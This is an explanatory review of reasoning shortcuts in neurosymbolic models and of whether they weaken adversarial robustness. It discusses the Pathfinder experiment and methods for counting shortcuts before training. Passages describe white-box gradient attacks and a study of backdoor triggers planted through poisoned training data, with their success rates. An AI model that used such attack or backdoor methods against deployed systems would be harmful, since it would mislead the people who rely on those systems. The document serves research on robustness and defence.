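# Measuring interpretability to detect reasoning shortcuts in neurosymbolic models, and the link to adversarial robustness

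## What is a reasoning shortcut in a neurosymbolic model?

A neurosymbolic model is an AI system with two parts: a neural network that recognises named properties in raw input, such as an image, and a symbolic program that applies explicit rules to those properties to work out an answer. The properties are called concepts (for example, "pedestrian" or "digit 4"), the network is called the concept extractor, and the answer is called the label. Researchers build these models for tasks where they already understand part of the problem. To add digits shown in images, for example, they can program the rules of addition, but they need a network to learn which pixels make a 4 because nobody can write that down by hand.

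A reasoning shortcut is a failure specific to neurosymbolic models. The model's labels are correct, but its concepts do not match their names. For example, the concept called "red light" might fire for pedestrians. Accuracy on the labels does not reveal this fault, which may also matter for security. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) describes models that took such a shortcut on one image task and were easier to attack than a plain neural network of about equal accuracy. Whether shortcuts cause this weakness, and whether measuring them could warn of it, depends heavily on how a shortcut is defined.

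### Training on labels alone

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) illustrates the division of labour with a handwritten formula. Given an image of "1 + 3 / 5", the neural network outputs a sequence of five symbols, and an ordinary algorithm parses the sequence and returns 1.6. Each training example pairs an image with a result. The training data don't label the individual symbols, so the network has to learn that the third one is a 3 from whether the result is correct.

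This arrangement saves much of the work of annotating concepts, and it can also reduce the amount of training data needed. Li and colleagues trained an agent to play a simplified PacMan maze, using a network that classified the contents of each cell and a program that searched for an enemy-free path to the goal. The agent succeeded 99.4% of the time after 50 training games, while a purely neural agent reached 84.9% after 50,000.

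Probability links the two parts. The concept extractor assigns a probability to every concept vector, meaning every complete assignment of values to the concepts. The model then adds up the probabilities of all the concept vectors from which the program derives a given label:

p(y | x) = the sum of p(c | x) over all c with b(c) = y

In this formula x is the input, y the label, c a concept vector and b the symbolic program.

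The standard example in the literature on shortcuts, simplified from the driving dataset BDD-OIA, is a car that must stop if its dashcam image contains a pedestrian or a red light. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, describes an image for which the extractor outputs a probability of 0.9 for "red light" and 0.2 for "pedestrian". If the two are independent, "red light only" has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, "pedestrian only" has 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and "both" has 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. All three lead to "stop", so the probability of "stop" is their sum, 0.92, and "go" gets the remaining 0.08. Training adjusts the network by gradient descent to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and the concepts affect it only through this sum.

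DeepProbLog, introduced by Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), is probably the best-known system for computing the sum exactly. It extends ProbLog, a variant of the logic programming language Prolog in which facts have probabilities, by adding "neural predicates", which are facts whose probabilities a neural network computes for each input. *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (2024) sets out the semantics. Each possible world is one choice of which facts are true, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those choices. The probability of an answer is the total probability of the worlds in which it holds. Because the number of worlds grows exponentially with the number of facts, DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a circuit that avoids much of the repeated work, but the worst case is still intractable.

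Scallop, a language developed by Li and colleagues, trades exactness for speed. It builds on Datalog, a database-oriented relative of Prolog, and usually keeps only the k most likely proofs of each label, where a proof is a set of facts sufficient to derive the label. Richards and colleagues, who ran all their experiments on Scallop with k between 1 and 20, explain this with two handwritten digits from 0 to 2. The sum 2 has three proofs: 0 + 2, 1 + 1 and 2 + 0. If their probabilities are 0.02, 0.42 and 0.04, DeepProbLog would compute the exact total, 0.48. Scallop computes 0.42 at its default of k = 1 and 0.48 at k = 3.

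### Pedestrians and red lights

In the car example, the probability of "stop" is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p), where r and p are the probabilities of "red light" and "pedestrian". Swapping r and p doesn't change this value. So when a training image of a pedestrian is labeled "stop", an extractor that outputs "red light" with certainty has zero loss, as does one that outputs "pedestrian" with certainty.

Here are the four possible situations under the correct grounding (the link between a concept's name and what activates the concept) and under two wrong groundings.

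| In the image | Correct concepts | Swapped concepts | Merged concepts | Label in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | none | none | none | go |
| pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | red light | stop |
| red light only | red light | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| both | both | both | red light | stop |

The table covers every combination, so more images or cleaner labels won't help. The wrong models already predict every label correctly, which leaves training nothing to correct. Training on labels does rule out some wrong groundings. For example, an extractor that recognises red lights but never reports a pedestrian in any form would produce "go" in the second row, and training would penalise that wrong label.

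The swap is possible because the rule is symmetric in its two conditions. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) also attributes shortcuts to symmetry, but it defines a shortcut as a solution to a constraint satisfaction problem. In one of its examples, the rule is that the digits in two images must sum to 3. That rule still holds if the extractor consistently reads 0 as 3, 3 as 0, 1 as 2 and 2 as 1.

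A network may learn the right concepts even when a shortcut is possible, either by luck or because they are easier to learn, but the evidence suggests that one shouldn't count on it. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) used DeepProbLog's method to train a network to predict the parity of three bits (whether the number of ones is odd). The concepts were the bits themselves, so the network only had to copy its input, yet it learned wrong concepts even though the training data held every combination without noise. This toy experiment doesn't show how common shortcuts are in deployed systems. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that this frequency is hard to gauge, though they list many standard benchmarks on which models have learned shortcuts.

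### The formal definition

Let c be the true concept vector of an input, and let a(c) be the vector that the extractor outputs for it. The function a is a relabelling of concepts. A deterministic reasoning shortcut is a relabelling that differs from the identity, that the network is able to learn, and that satisfies

b(a(c)) = b(c) for every concept vector c in the training data.

In the swapped-car example, the vectors have the form (pedestrian, red light). An image with only a pedestrian has c = (1, 0), the extractor outputs a(c) = (0, 1), and the program b returns "stop" for both. "Deterministic" means that each true vector maps to a single predicted vector with probability one. The definition assumes that the image determines which concepts are present and that the concepts determine the label. Both assumptions hold for clean digit images and for the simplified car, but the first is less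 likely to hold in night-time fog.

The phrase "in the training data" distinguishes this definition from an earlier one. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a shortcut as a distribution over concepts that fits the training labels as well as any other but differs from the true one. The 2026 definition, stated in terms of relabellings, also covers an extractor that gets every combination in the training data right but fails on one that never occurred there. Training the car only on images with at most one hazard might produce such a model.

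A network can also spread its probability over several wrong groundings, for instance by giving a pedestrian some probability of being a red light. These are non-deterministic shortcuts. In probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog, under the two assumptions above, every non-deterministic shortcut is a mixture of deterministic solutions, so a task without deterministic shortcuts has no shortcuts at all. All the main designs share the same deterministic shortcuts, because once the extractor puts all its probability on one concept vector, exact summation and the various approximations return the same label. Changing the reasoning engine therefore won't remove them.

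Machine learning researchers also use the word "shortcut" in an older sense, for a network's reliance on a spurious feature of the input. A network that should recognise cows may respond to green pasture instead, because most cows in its training images stand on grass. This kind of shortcut tends to fail when the feature and the label no longer occur together, so a dataset with cows on beaches will penalise it. A reasoning shortcut doesn't require a spurious feature. The swapped car responds to real pedestrians and real red lights but gives them the wrong names. The two kinds of shortcut can occur together, since a concept extractor is a neural network and might detect "pedestrian" by the pavement behind it.

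A third failure, satisfying a rule trivially, gets confused with these. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes it from wrong groundings. Suppose the training objective rewards a model only for obeying the rule "if P, then Q". A model that always outputs "not P" obeys it perfectly and learns nothing about Q. In the car example, the labels prevent this for pedestrians, as the extractor that never reports them shows.

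### Four causes

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trace shortcuts to four factors, each corresponding to a part of the definition: the program b, the range of vectors c, the condition that a relabelling has to meet, and the set of relabellings that the network can learn. We can also use these parts to count a task's shortcuts before training a model.

Whether a model can learn a reasoning shortcut depends first on the rules. Take two binary concepts, C1 and C2. If the label is 2 × C1 + C2, each of the four concept vectors has its own label (0, 1, 2 or 3), so a model that gets the labels right must also get the concepts right, provided that the training data contain all four vectors. If the label is "C1 or C2", three of the four vectors share one label, and the extractor can confuse those three without changing the label. Most useful rules are more like the second case, because they reduce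 many details to a few decisions.

More training examples can rule out reasoning shortcuts in some tasks. The 2026 overview considers digit addition with just two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. An extractor could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every incorrect reading, because the first sum forces 5 to be read as 5, which fixes 4 and 3, and then 2. Adding examples can't help in the car case, because the data already cover all four possible situations.

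Adding a reconstruction term to the training objective can also help. This term penalises the model if a second network can't recover the input from the predicted concepts. It discourages the merged car's shortcut, where "red light" could mean either hazard, but not the swapped car's, where the concepts keep all the information under exchanged names. In the parity experiment of Marconato and colleagues, the network still learned wrong concepts after they added such a term.

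The fourth cause is the family of functions that the network can learn. An extractor that takes in two digit images at once could report the digits in swapped order without changing the sum. An extractor that processes each image separately, with the same weights, cannot do this, and the full digit-addition task has no shortcuts left for it. But the same restriction doesn't rule out shortcuts in every task. If the task is to compute the parity of two bits, an extractor that processes each bit separately can still flip both without changing the parity.

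### What a wrong grounding spoils

A reasoning shortcut does no harm if people want only accurate labels that obey the rules, and the car keeps driving under the same rules on the same kind of roads. Marconato and colleagues make this point in their overview, explaining that models with and without shortcuts can be equally accurate and that the symbolic program enforces the rules in both. Shortcuts become a problem when somebody relies on the concepts themselves.

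Explanations are the obvious case. If the swapped car stopped for a pedestrian, it would give as its reason a red light that isn't there. A passenger might notice the error, but an auditor with only a log of concept values and no images would not, because the log would be entirely consistent with the traffic rules.

Reuse on new tasks is more dangerous. Suppose a developer moves the trained extractor into an autonomous ambulance, whose program allows it to pass red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. When a pedestrian steps out, the extractor labels them a red light, so the ambulance drives on. Training the model on both tasks at once could have prevented this mistake, because the swapped concepts would have produced wrong labels. Later training can also spread the error. If developers add stop signs to the car's rules, the network may learn to group them with "red light",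 a concept that was already wrong.

Reasoning shortcuts can also undermine concept-based verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a model has some property stated in terms of concepts. An engineer translates the trained network and the rules into logic, then uses a solver to check whether, say, the ambulance ever drives on while "pedestrian" is active. For the swapped ambulance, the solver can correctly prove that it never does. But this model's "pedestrian" concept tracks red lights, so the proof doesn't rule out driving on when a real pedestrian is present. Comparing predicted and true concepts on a test set would expose the swap quickly, but most projects don't have the concept labels to do this.

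The finding of Richards and colleagues would add weak robustness to this list. It would also cast doubt on the claim that shortcuts are harmless when only labels matter, since an attack can make the model predict the wrong label.

### Some vocabulary for attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model get it wrong. The altered image usually looks unchanged to a person.

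The perturbation limit is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Researchers often set it by capping the change to any single pixel (the L∞ norm). Richards and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 for their digit images, or about 8 of 255 brightness levels. A robustness figure means little without its limit, since almost any model fails if the attacker can change the whole image.

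In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including the network's weights and, for a neurosymbolic model, the symbolic program.

A gradient attack uses this knowledge to calculate which way to change each pixel to increase the model's error the most. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps in that direction and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one. Richards and colleagues used 100 steps on the digit tasks. Because Scallop and DeepProbLog are differentiable, the calculation can run from the label back through the program and the concept extractor to the pixels, following the same route as in training.

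A backdoor is a weakness that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with part of its training data. The model learns to react to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, which the attacker uses once the model is in service. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) tested neurosymbolic models against backdoors on four reasoning tasks and found that the protection from the rules depended strongly on the task. The symbolic program can reject the attacker's target output if it contradicts the rules, but the attacker can still produce a target output that satisfies them. The neural network learns the trigger in either case.

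## Which experiment linked shortcuts to adversarial weakness?

The link rests on one task, an image puzzle called Pathfinder. Richards and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, used it in a broad comparison of neurosymbolic and purely neural models. They wanted to know whether neurosymbolic models offer more "assurance", meaning resistance to attacks and ordinary image corruption, well-calibrated confidence, equal accuracy for different groups of users, and interpretability. They were not looking for shortcuts in particular.

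The experiment involved training neural and neurosymbolic models on six tasks. For each task, both models use the same backbone, the layers that turn an image or a sound into numerical features. The neural model uses further learned layers to turn these features into a label, while the neurosymbolic model uses them to predict concepts, from which a Scallop program computes the label. Because the backbone is the same, a difference in robustness should come from what follows it.

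### How they scored an attack

The attacks are white-box and perturb every test example. The score is

attack success rate = (accuracy − accuracy under attack) / accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of a model's accuracy that the attack removes. A model that falls from 80% to 20% accuracy has an attack success rate of 0.75. The accuracy left after the attack is the original accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). This is worth computing because the rate alone can mislead when one model started out much less accurate than the other.

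### Pathfinder

A Pathfinder image is 32 by 32 pixels and shows two white dots and some dashed lines on a dark background. The model has to decide whether the dashes connect the dots. In the neurosymbolic version, the network identifies where the dots are and which positions the dashes join, and a very short program from Li and colleagues follows the connections. In this program, a path runs from x to y if a dash joins them, or if a path runs from x to some point z and a dash joins z to y. The answer is yes if a path runs between two different dots.

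Richards and colleagues applied this at the level of single pixels. Their network outputs 1,024 dot facts, one for each pixel, and 1,984 path facts, which matches the number of neighbouring pixel pairs (31 in each of the 32 rows and 32 columns). Training supplies only the yes-or-no answer, so the network has to learn the meaning of about 3,000 facts from one bit per image.

When the group plotted the predicted facts over the images, they saw the same small circuit of dots and connections in the same region every time, regardless of where the real dots and dashes were. The network gave its answer by switching a single dot on or off. They write that this happened routinely and for more than one value of k, the number of proofs that Scallop keeps for each label.

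The program shows why one dot is enough. Suppose the network always reports a dot at position A and an unbroken path from A to position B, all with probability close to 1. The program then finds two connected dots exactly when the network also reports a dot at B, so the probability of "yes" is the probability of that dot. The other facts never change, so they carry no information about the image. The network is in effect an ordinary yes-or-no classifier whose output happens to be named "dot at B".

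This is an extreme version of the merged car in the driving example, with only two predicted concept vectors for all possible images. It does not quite meet the formal definition of a reasoning shortcut, which requires correct labels on the training data, because these models get more than a quarter of their answers wrong. The decisive dot could also be responding to a spurious feature that tends to occur in connected images, which would be a shortcut in the older sense. Plots of the concepts can show that the grounding is wrong, but not what the dot responds to.

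The attack used projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 0.03 per pixel, and it degraded the neurosymbolic models' performance much more than the neural model's.

| Model | Accuracy | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 0.726 | 0.713 | about 0.21 |
| Neurosymbolic, k = 1 | 0.727 | 0.971 | about 0.02 |
| Neurosymbolic, k = 3 | 0.734 | 0.990 | about 0.007 |

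Under attack, all three models score below the 50% expected from random guessing. The neural model still answers about one image in five correctly, while the neurosymbolic models get almost none right.

A developer could not have spotted the problem from the ordinary test results. All three models had nearly the same accuracy and were about equally well calibrated. The expected calibration error, which measures the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy, was 0.036 for the neural model and 0.026 and 0.038 for the neurosymbolic ones, so the best-calibrated model was one with a shortcut. Richards and colleagues point out that someone choosing by accuracy alone might well pick the neurosymbolic model. They also expected the neurosymbolic models to perform poorly under ordinary corruption such as blur, but did not test this on Pathfinder.

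### The other five tasks

Neurosymbolic models aren't always easier to attack, so the Pathfinder result needs a special explanation. Here are the results on four of the other tasks, given as ranges where Richards and colleagues trained models with several values of k.

| Task | Attack success, neural | Attack success, neurosymbolic | Accuracy under attack, neural (arithmetic) | Accuracy under attack, neurosymbolic (arithmetic) |
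|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.080 | 0.045–0.049 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Sum of three digits | 0.181 | 0.066–0.067 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Counting 3s and 4s in three images | 0.100 | 0.045–0.050 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Counting 3s and 4s in five images | 0.314 | 0.071–0.090 | 0.67 | 0.89–0.92 |
| Leaf classification | 0.600 | 0.679–0.786 | 0.35 | 0.18–0.26 |
| Spoken words | 0.664 | 0.810–0.869 | 0.29 | 0.11–0.16 |

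On the digit tasks, the neurosymbolic models were clearly more robust. Richards and colleagues attribute this to the models' fixed arithmetic. They argue that the neural model must also learn addition or counting, which gives an attacker something extra to exploit, and that this effect grows with the number of images. They also tested sums of five digits, but the neural model's accuracy on that task was only 0.283 before any attack, so its attack success rate of 0.991 is weak evidence about robustness.

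The neurosymbolic model kept its advantage with less training data. With a quarter of the usual data for sums of three digits, it had an accuracy of 0.964 and an attack success rate of 0.081, compared with 0.931 and 0.335 for the neural model.

The leaf task has 11 classes with 40 images each. The network predicts a leaf's shape, margin and texture, and the program derives the class from these. Every model failed completely at the usual limit of 0.03, so the group lowered it to 0.007, where the neural model was more robust than the neurosymbolic ones. The speech task uses 13 short words: the digits, "hey", "yes" and "no". The network fills up to six slots with phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, from a set of 24. The neurosymbolic models were again easier to attack, even though two of the four were slightly more accurate than the neural one. This comparison is imperfect because the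 two kinds of speech model were trained with different loss functions.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the attack removed 94% to 97% of each model's accuracy. For three of the four neurosymbolic models, the paper's table contradicts its remark that the neural model kept more accuracy under attack.

The number of proofs, k, seems to have little effect on attack success. When Richards and colleagues ran digit, photograph, leaf and speech models trained with a larger k at k = 1, the attack success rates barely changed.

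### Does the shortcut explain the weakness?

Richards and colleagues make a stronger claim in their discussion than in their results. When reporting the Pathfinder results, they write that the shortcut is "closely related" to poor robustness, but in the discussion they write that shortcuts are "leading to increased adversarial vulnerability". The experiment supports the first claim for two models on one task, but it can't support the second, mainly because it lacks a control.

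Richards and colleagues compared the shortcut models with a neural network that has no concepts. The models differ in their grounding, but also in whether they have a symbolic program, in their output layers and in the path the gradient takes back to the pixels, and any of these differences could have produced the gap in robustness. A better control would be a neurosymbolic Pathfinder model that finds the real dots and dashes. If that model resisted the attack and the shortcut models did not, the shortcut would be a likely cause.

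It is also odd to blame the shortcut for the neurosymbolic model's extra weakness. If the circuit works as the plots suggest, the model has become a yes-or-no classifier on the same backbone as the neural model, which is also how Richards and colleagues explain the equal accuracy. The two models should then be about equally robust too. The extra weakness must come from some difference between the two classifiers, but the paper doesn't identify it.

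A well-grounded Pathfinder model may be achievable. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025), a paper on running Scallop-style programs on graphics processors, reports Pathfinder accuracies of 87.42% for neurosymbolic models and 71.40% for neural ones. Richards and colleagues' models reached about 73%, close to the neural figure. *Lobster* also shows the graph that one trained model extracted from an image, with the endpoints and the connections between them marked. This single example omits some predicted connections for clarity, and the paper reports no score for grounding, so it doesn't establish that the model had learned the right concepts in general.

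The choice of concepts may explain part of the difference. In *Lobster*, each point of the grid stands for a square region of pixels, whereas Richards and colleagues used one dot fact per pixel. Li and colleagues had warned that a symbol for every small dash and dot would require the network to segment the image precisely, so they used a simple grid. Richards and colleagues concluded that their models ground symbols poorly at the pixel level. Their results may therefore reflect an unusually hard grounding problem more than a weakness of neurosymbolic models in general.

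Another weakness is the short attack on Pathfinder. The attacker had only 10 steps there, because the neurosymbolic models were slow to evaluate, compared with 100 on the digit and photograph tasks and 200 on the leaf and speech tasks. A longer attack normally does at least as much damage as a short one. The k = 3 model had already lost 99% of its accuracy, while the neural model still had 29% of its accuracy left to lose, so more steps could close the gap but could hardly widen it. Without a longer run, we don't know whether the neural model is more robust or just takes more steps to break.

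The missing error bars worry me less​ than the missing control would suggest they should, but they are a gap all the same.

The group did report spreads for the experiments with reduced training data. The largest spread in attack success rate was 0.13, on photographs, about half the Pathfinder gap of 0.26 to 0.28. But the spread across repeated Pathfinder runs could exceed 0.13, since different runs might produce different circuits, or none.

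The diagnosis of the shortcut also rests on visual inspection. Richards and colleagues did not measure how far the predicted dots and paths overlap with the real ones, or how little the circuit changes between images, though both are possible in principle. The circuit they show is so blatant that the diagnosis is probably right. But both models have the shortcut, and without a score the experiment can't show whether one has it more severely than the other, or whether robustness falls as the shortcut gets worse.

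The other tasks make it harder to argue that shortcuts cause adversarial weakness. When the task is to count 3s and 4s, an extractor that swaps the two digits still gets every count right, as does one that reads every 0 as a 7. If the network chooses among ten digits, as in Li and colleagues' version of the task, training only teaches it to separate 3s and 4s from the other digits. It therefore very probably learned a wrong grounding. Yet on this task the neurosymbolic models were more robust than the neural ones at every number of images.

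The speech task showed the opposite pattern. If the program lists one sequence of phonemes for each word, a model that is certain of the right word must also have the right phonemes, which leaves little room for a reasoning shortcut. Yet the neurosymbolic models were easier to attack than their neural counterparts. Richards and colleagues did not inspect the concepts on either task, so the conclusions about shortcuts on both tasks are inferences from the rules. If they are correct, a shortcut is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a neurosymbolic model weaker than its neural counterpart.

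Another explanation fits all the results about as well. Neurosymbolic models did better where the program handled arithmetic that the neural model would otherwise have had to learn, and worse on leaves, speech and Pathfinder, where the hard part is perception. The difficulty of perception could explain the Pathfinder result without a shortcut, so the shortcut may be incidental, though this explanation is no better tested than the original one.

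### The proposal and what came after it

Richards and colleagues left mitigating shortcuts to others but suggested two approaches. Training could reward the model for producing different symbolic representations for different images, which would directly penalise a fixed circuit. Alternatively, the architecture could restrict how freely developers attach symbols to pixels.

Their proposal about measurement is a single sentence in the section on limitations and future work. They describe "quantitative measurements of interpretability for detecting reasoning shortcuts" as "a strong path forward for verification of neurosymbolic methods", and give the relation with adversarial robustness as the reason. They do not specify there what to measure, on which data, what value would count as a warning, or whether "verification" means a mathematical proof or a more general check before deployment.

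The paper's treatment of interpretability shows why a numerical measure would help. Richards and colleagues rank a model as more interpretable if it has an intermediate representation and a trace of how it reached its answer. Every neurosymbolic model meets both criteria by construction, including the Pathfinder models whose dots and paths had nothing to do with the image. A person exposed the shortcut by comparing the concepts with the image, which the ranking does not require.

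A limited search found no later work in which the group defines such a measure or repeats the Pathfinder experiment. A university repository lists the paper by Richards and colleagues, dated 13 February 2025, but leaves the field for an original publication empty, so the paper may not have been peer reviewed.

The closest later study is *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, from September 2026. It doesn't cite Richards and colleagues, and it mentions reasoning shortcuts without measuring them. But it does test backdoor attacks, whereas Richards and colleagues announced such a test and reported no results for it in their tables. It is also better controlled, since its DeepProbLog and neural models share an encoder and each experiment uses five random seeds.

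Its attack success rate differs from the one above. It is the share of images the model classified correctly before the attacker added the trigger but misclassified afterward. When any wrong answer counted as a success, the symbolic program gave no consistent protection on single-digit addition. With a small patch as the trigger, the rate was 0.926 for DeepProbLog and 0.984 for the neural model, while with a subtle warping of the image it was 0.864 and 0.556.

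The rules mattered much more when the attacker wanted one particular answer. The study introduces reachability, the largest share of inputs that a trigger could send to the chosen label by forcing one fixed concept. In a multiplication task, the image supplies one digit and the attacker can't change the other. No two digits multiply to 13, so a target of 13 has a reachability of 0, and every attack on DeepProbLog with that target failed. Forcing the digit in the image to 0 always gives a product of 0, so a target of 0 has a reachability of 1, and the three attacks that worked on the neural model succeeded against DeepProbLog at rates between 0.913 and 0.999.

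In Pathfinder, every concept comes from the image and both answers are possible, so by this measure the rules block no answer, with or without a shortcut. The same is true of the digit sums of Richards and colleagues, where every digit comes from an image, but there the neurosymbolic models were more robust. Reachability therefore can't explain why the two results differ. Neither study measured grounding, so the role of the shortcut remains untested.

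## Can a task be checked for shortcuts before training?

Small tasks with explicit rules can be checked for shortcuts before training. A developer knows or can assume the rules, the concept combinations in the training data and what the network is able to learn, so they can count the shortcuts without images or a trained network. The count is the number of relabellings, other than the correct one, that leave every training label unchanged.

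### Counting by hand

The arithmetic is simplest for an extractor that can learn any relabelling, trained on data that contain every combination of concepts. Such an extractor can send each true concept vector to any vector with the same label, and its choice for one vector doesn't restrict the others. If n vectors share a label, each has n possible destinations, which makes n^n possibilities for that label. Multiplying over the labels gives

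relabellings that fit = the product of n^n over all labels

The number of shortcuts is one less than the number of groundings that fit, because the correct grounding is one of them. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues gave a closed formula for this case in 2023.

In the driving example, one concept vector gives "go" and three give "stop". The product is 1 × 27 = 27 relabellings, and 26 of them are shortcuts (own calculation), including the swapped car and the merged car. Others are stranger, such as an extractor that reports both hazards when only a pedestrian is present, and only a pedestrian when both hazards are present.

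Gaps in the data increase the number of relabellings that fit. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, no label constrains that vector, so it can map to any of the four vectors. The count rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

Restrictions on the extractor lower it, often by a lot. Consider digit addition with one recogniser that reads each image separately. A relabelling now assigns one reading to each digit, wherever the digit appears. Suppose the training set has two images, "45" with the label 9 and "32" with the label 5. Ten pairs of readings for 4 and 5 add up to 9, and six pairs of readings for 3 and 2 add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 relabellings fit. More images cut this down quickly (own calculation):

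| Training images | Relabellings that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| "45" → 9, "32" → 5 | 60 | 59 |
| the same, plus "43" → 7 | 6 | 5 |
| the same, plus "22" → 4 | 1 | 0 |

The image "43" links the two sums. If the recogniser reads 4 as t, it must read 5 as 9 − t, 3 as 7 − t and 2 as t − 2, and all four are digits only when t is from 2 to 7. With the image "22" added, it must read 2 as 2, so t is 4. These counts cover only the four digits that occur in the images, which don't constrain how the recogniser reads the other six.

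### A tool that counts

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024) automated the count with a program called countrss, presented in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*. The program is part of their suite, rsbench, which also includes tasks that are prone to shortcuts, data generators and metrics for concept quality.

The program represents a relabelling as a grid of zeros and ones that converts true concepts into predicted ones. It then writes the requirement "every training example gets its correct label" as a logical formula over the grid's entries. Each solution to the formula is one relabelling that meets this requirement. Software called a model counter counts the solutions, exactly for smaller tasks and approximately for larger ones.

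Bortolotti and colleagues tried the program on two rules over three bits, AND and XOR. AND is true if all three bits are 1, and XOR is true if an odd number of them are 1.

| Training data | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| every combination | 6 | 24 |
| one example, label true | 48 | 192 |
| one example, label false | 336 | 192 |

The number jumps to 336 because seven of the eight concept vectors make AND false. An example labelled false therefore rules out only one vector, while an example labelled true leaves only one possible.

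These figures appear to include the correct relabelling, since the paper treats a task as affected when the count exceeds 1. They also depend on a restricted extractor. The full-data figures can be reproduced by assuming that each predicted bit depends on a different true bit. There are six ways to pair the bits, and XOR is unchanged by flipping none or any two of them, which gives 6 × 4 = 24. Without this restriction, the product formula gives 4^4 × 4^4 = 65,536 for XOR. The rule and data are the same in both cases, so a shortcut count means little without a description of the extractor.

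countrss relies on the two assumptions behind the formal definition: the image determines the concepts, and the concepts determine the label. It covers every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA, the one with real dashcam images. That is an awkward exception for a tool meant to warn of shortcuts before deployment.

### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino treat each kind of input, such as images of a 1, as a variable whose value is the concept the extractor assigns to it. The rules and training labels become constraints on these values. The shortcut multiplicity is the number of mappings from kinds of input to concepts that satisfy all the constraints, minus one for the intended mapping. By default, they count only one-to-one mappings, in which no two kinds of input share a concept.

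The paper's running example uses images of the digits 0 to 3. The readings of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the readings of 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both constraints, so the multiplicity is 7. The paper claims that fixing the reading of 1 as 1 leaves four mappings, but a recount gives two. The reading of 2 must then be 2, and the extractor either reads 0 and 3 correctly or swaps them. Four would be correct if different digits could share a reading. In another example in the same paper, two mappings also remain after one query about a digit's correct reading, which is consistent with the recount.

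The extended version of *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* adds a measure called ambiguity, the largest number of variables on which any two valid mappings disagree. In the four-digit example it is 4, because the intended mapping and the one that swaps both pairs disagree on all four variables. Ambiguity need not rise with multiplicity, since a task might have many shortcuts that each map only one or two concepts incorrectly, or a single shortcut that maps all of them incorrectly.

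Takemura and colleagues also looked for a quick test to replace the full count. Their candidate is a condition they call discrimination, which requires that swapping two concept values in a valid mapping never produces another valid mapping. Every task without one-to-one shortcuts meets this condition, because it has only one valid mapping and any swap changes that mapping.

Failing the swap test proves that a task has a shortcut, but passing doesn't rule one out. Suppose a task uses three digits, 0, 1 and 2, arranged in a circle so that 0 comes right after 2. The reading of 1 must come right after the reading of 0, and the reading of 2 right after the reading of 1. The intended readings (0, 1, 2) satisfy this, but so do two shortcuts, the rotations (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two values breaks the order, so the task still passes the test.

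The reliable method is an exhaustive search. Takemura and colleagues use answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds every set of facts that satisfies the given rules. Their procedure first confirms that the intended mapping satisfies the constraints, then excludes it and searches for other valid mappings. The solver lists any it finds, and these are the shortcuts. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts of the kind searched for.

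The search can also be used to remove shortcuts. The algorithm takes any shortcut it has found, chooses an input that the shortcut maps to the wrong concept, and adds a constraint that maps this input to the correct one. It repeats this until no shortcut remains. In the rotation example, one constraint is enough, because fixing one input's concept determines the other two. The four-digit example needs two, one for each pair. A developer could impose a constraint by labelling that concept in some training images, so the number of constraints roughly indicates how much annotation a task needs.

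Any such method is limited in how well it can scale. Deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. A shortcut is easy to check once found, but no known algorithm can always confirm quickly that none exists. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Finding the smallest repair from a given list of possible pins is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and many practical tasks may be much easier.

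### One-to-one checks miss merged concepts

Restricting the search to one-to-one mappings can hide shortcuts. The clearest case is MNIST-Half, a task in which the model adds handwritten digits from 0 to 4 but is trained on only some of the possible pairs: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6.

The first two sums fix the readings of 0 and 1. The other two leave three possibilities:

| True digit | Intended reading | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
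|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

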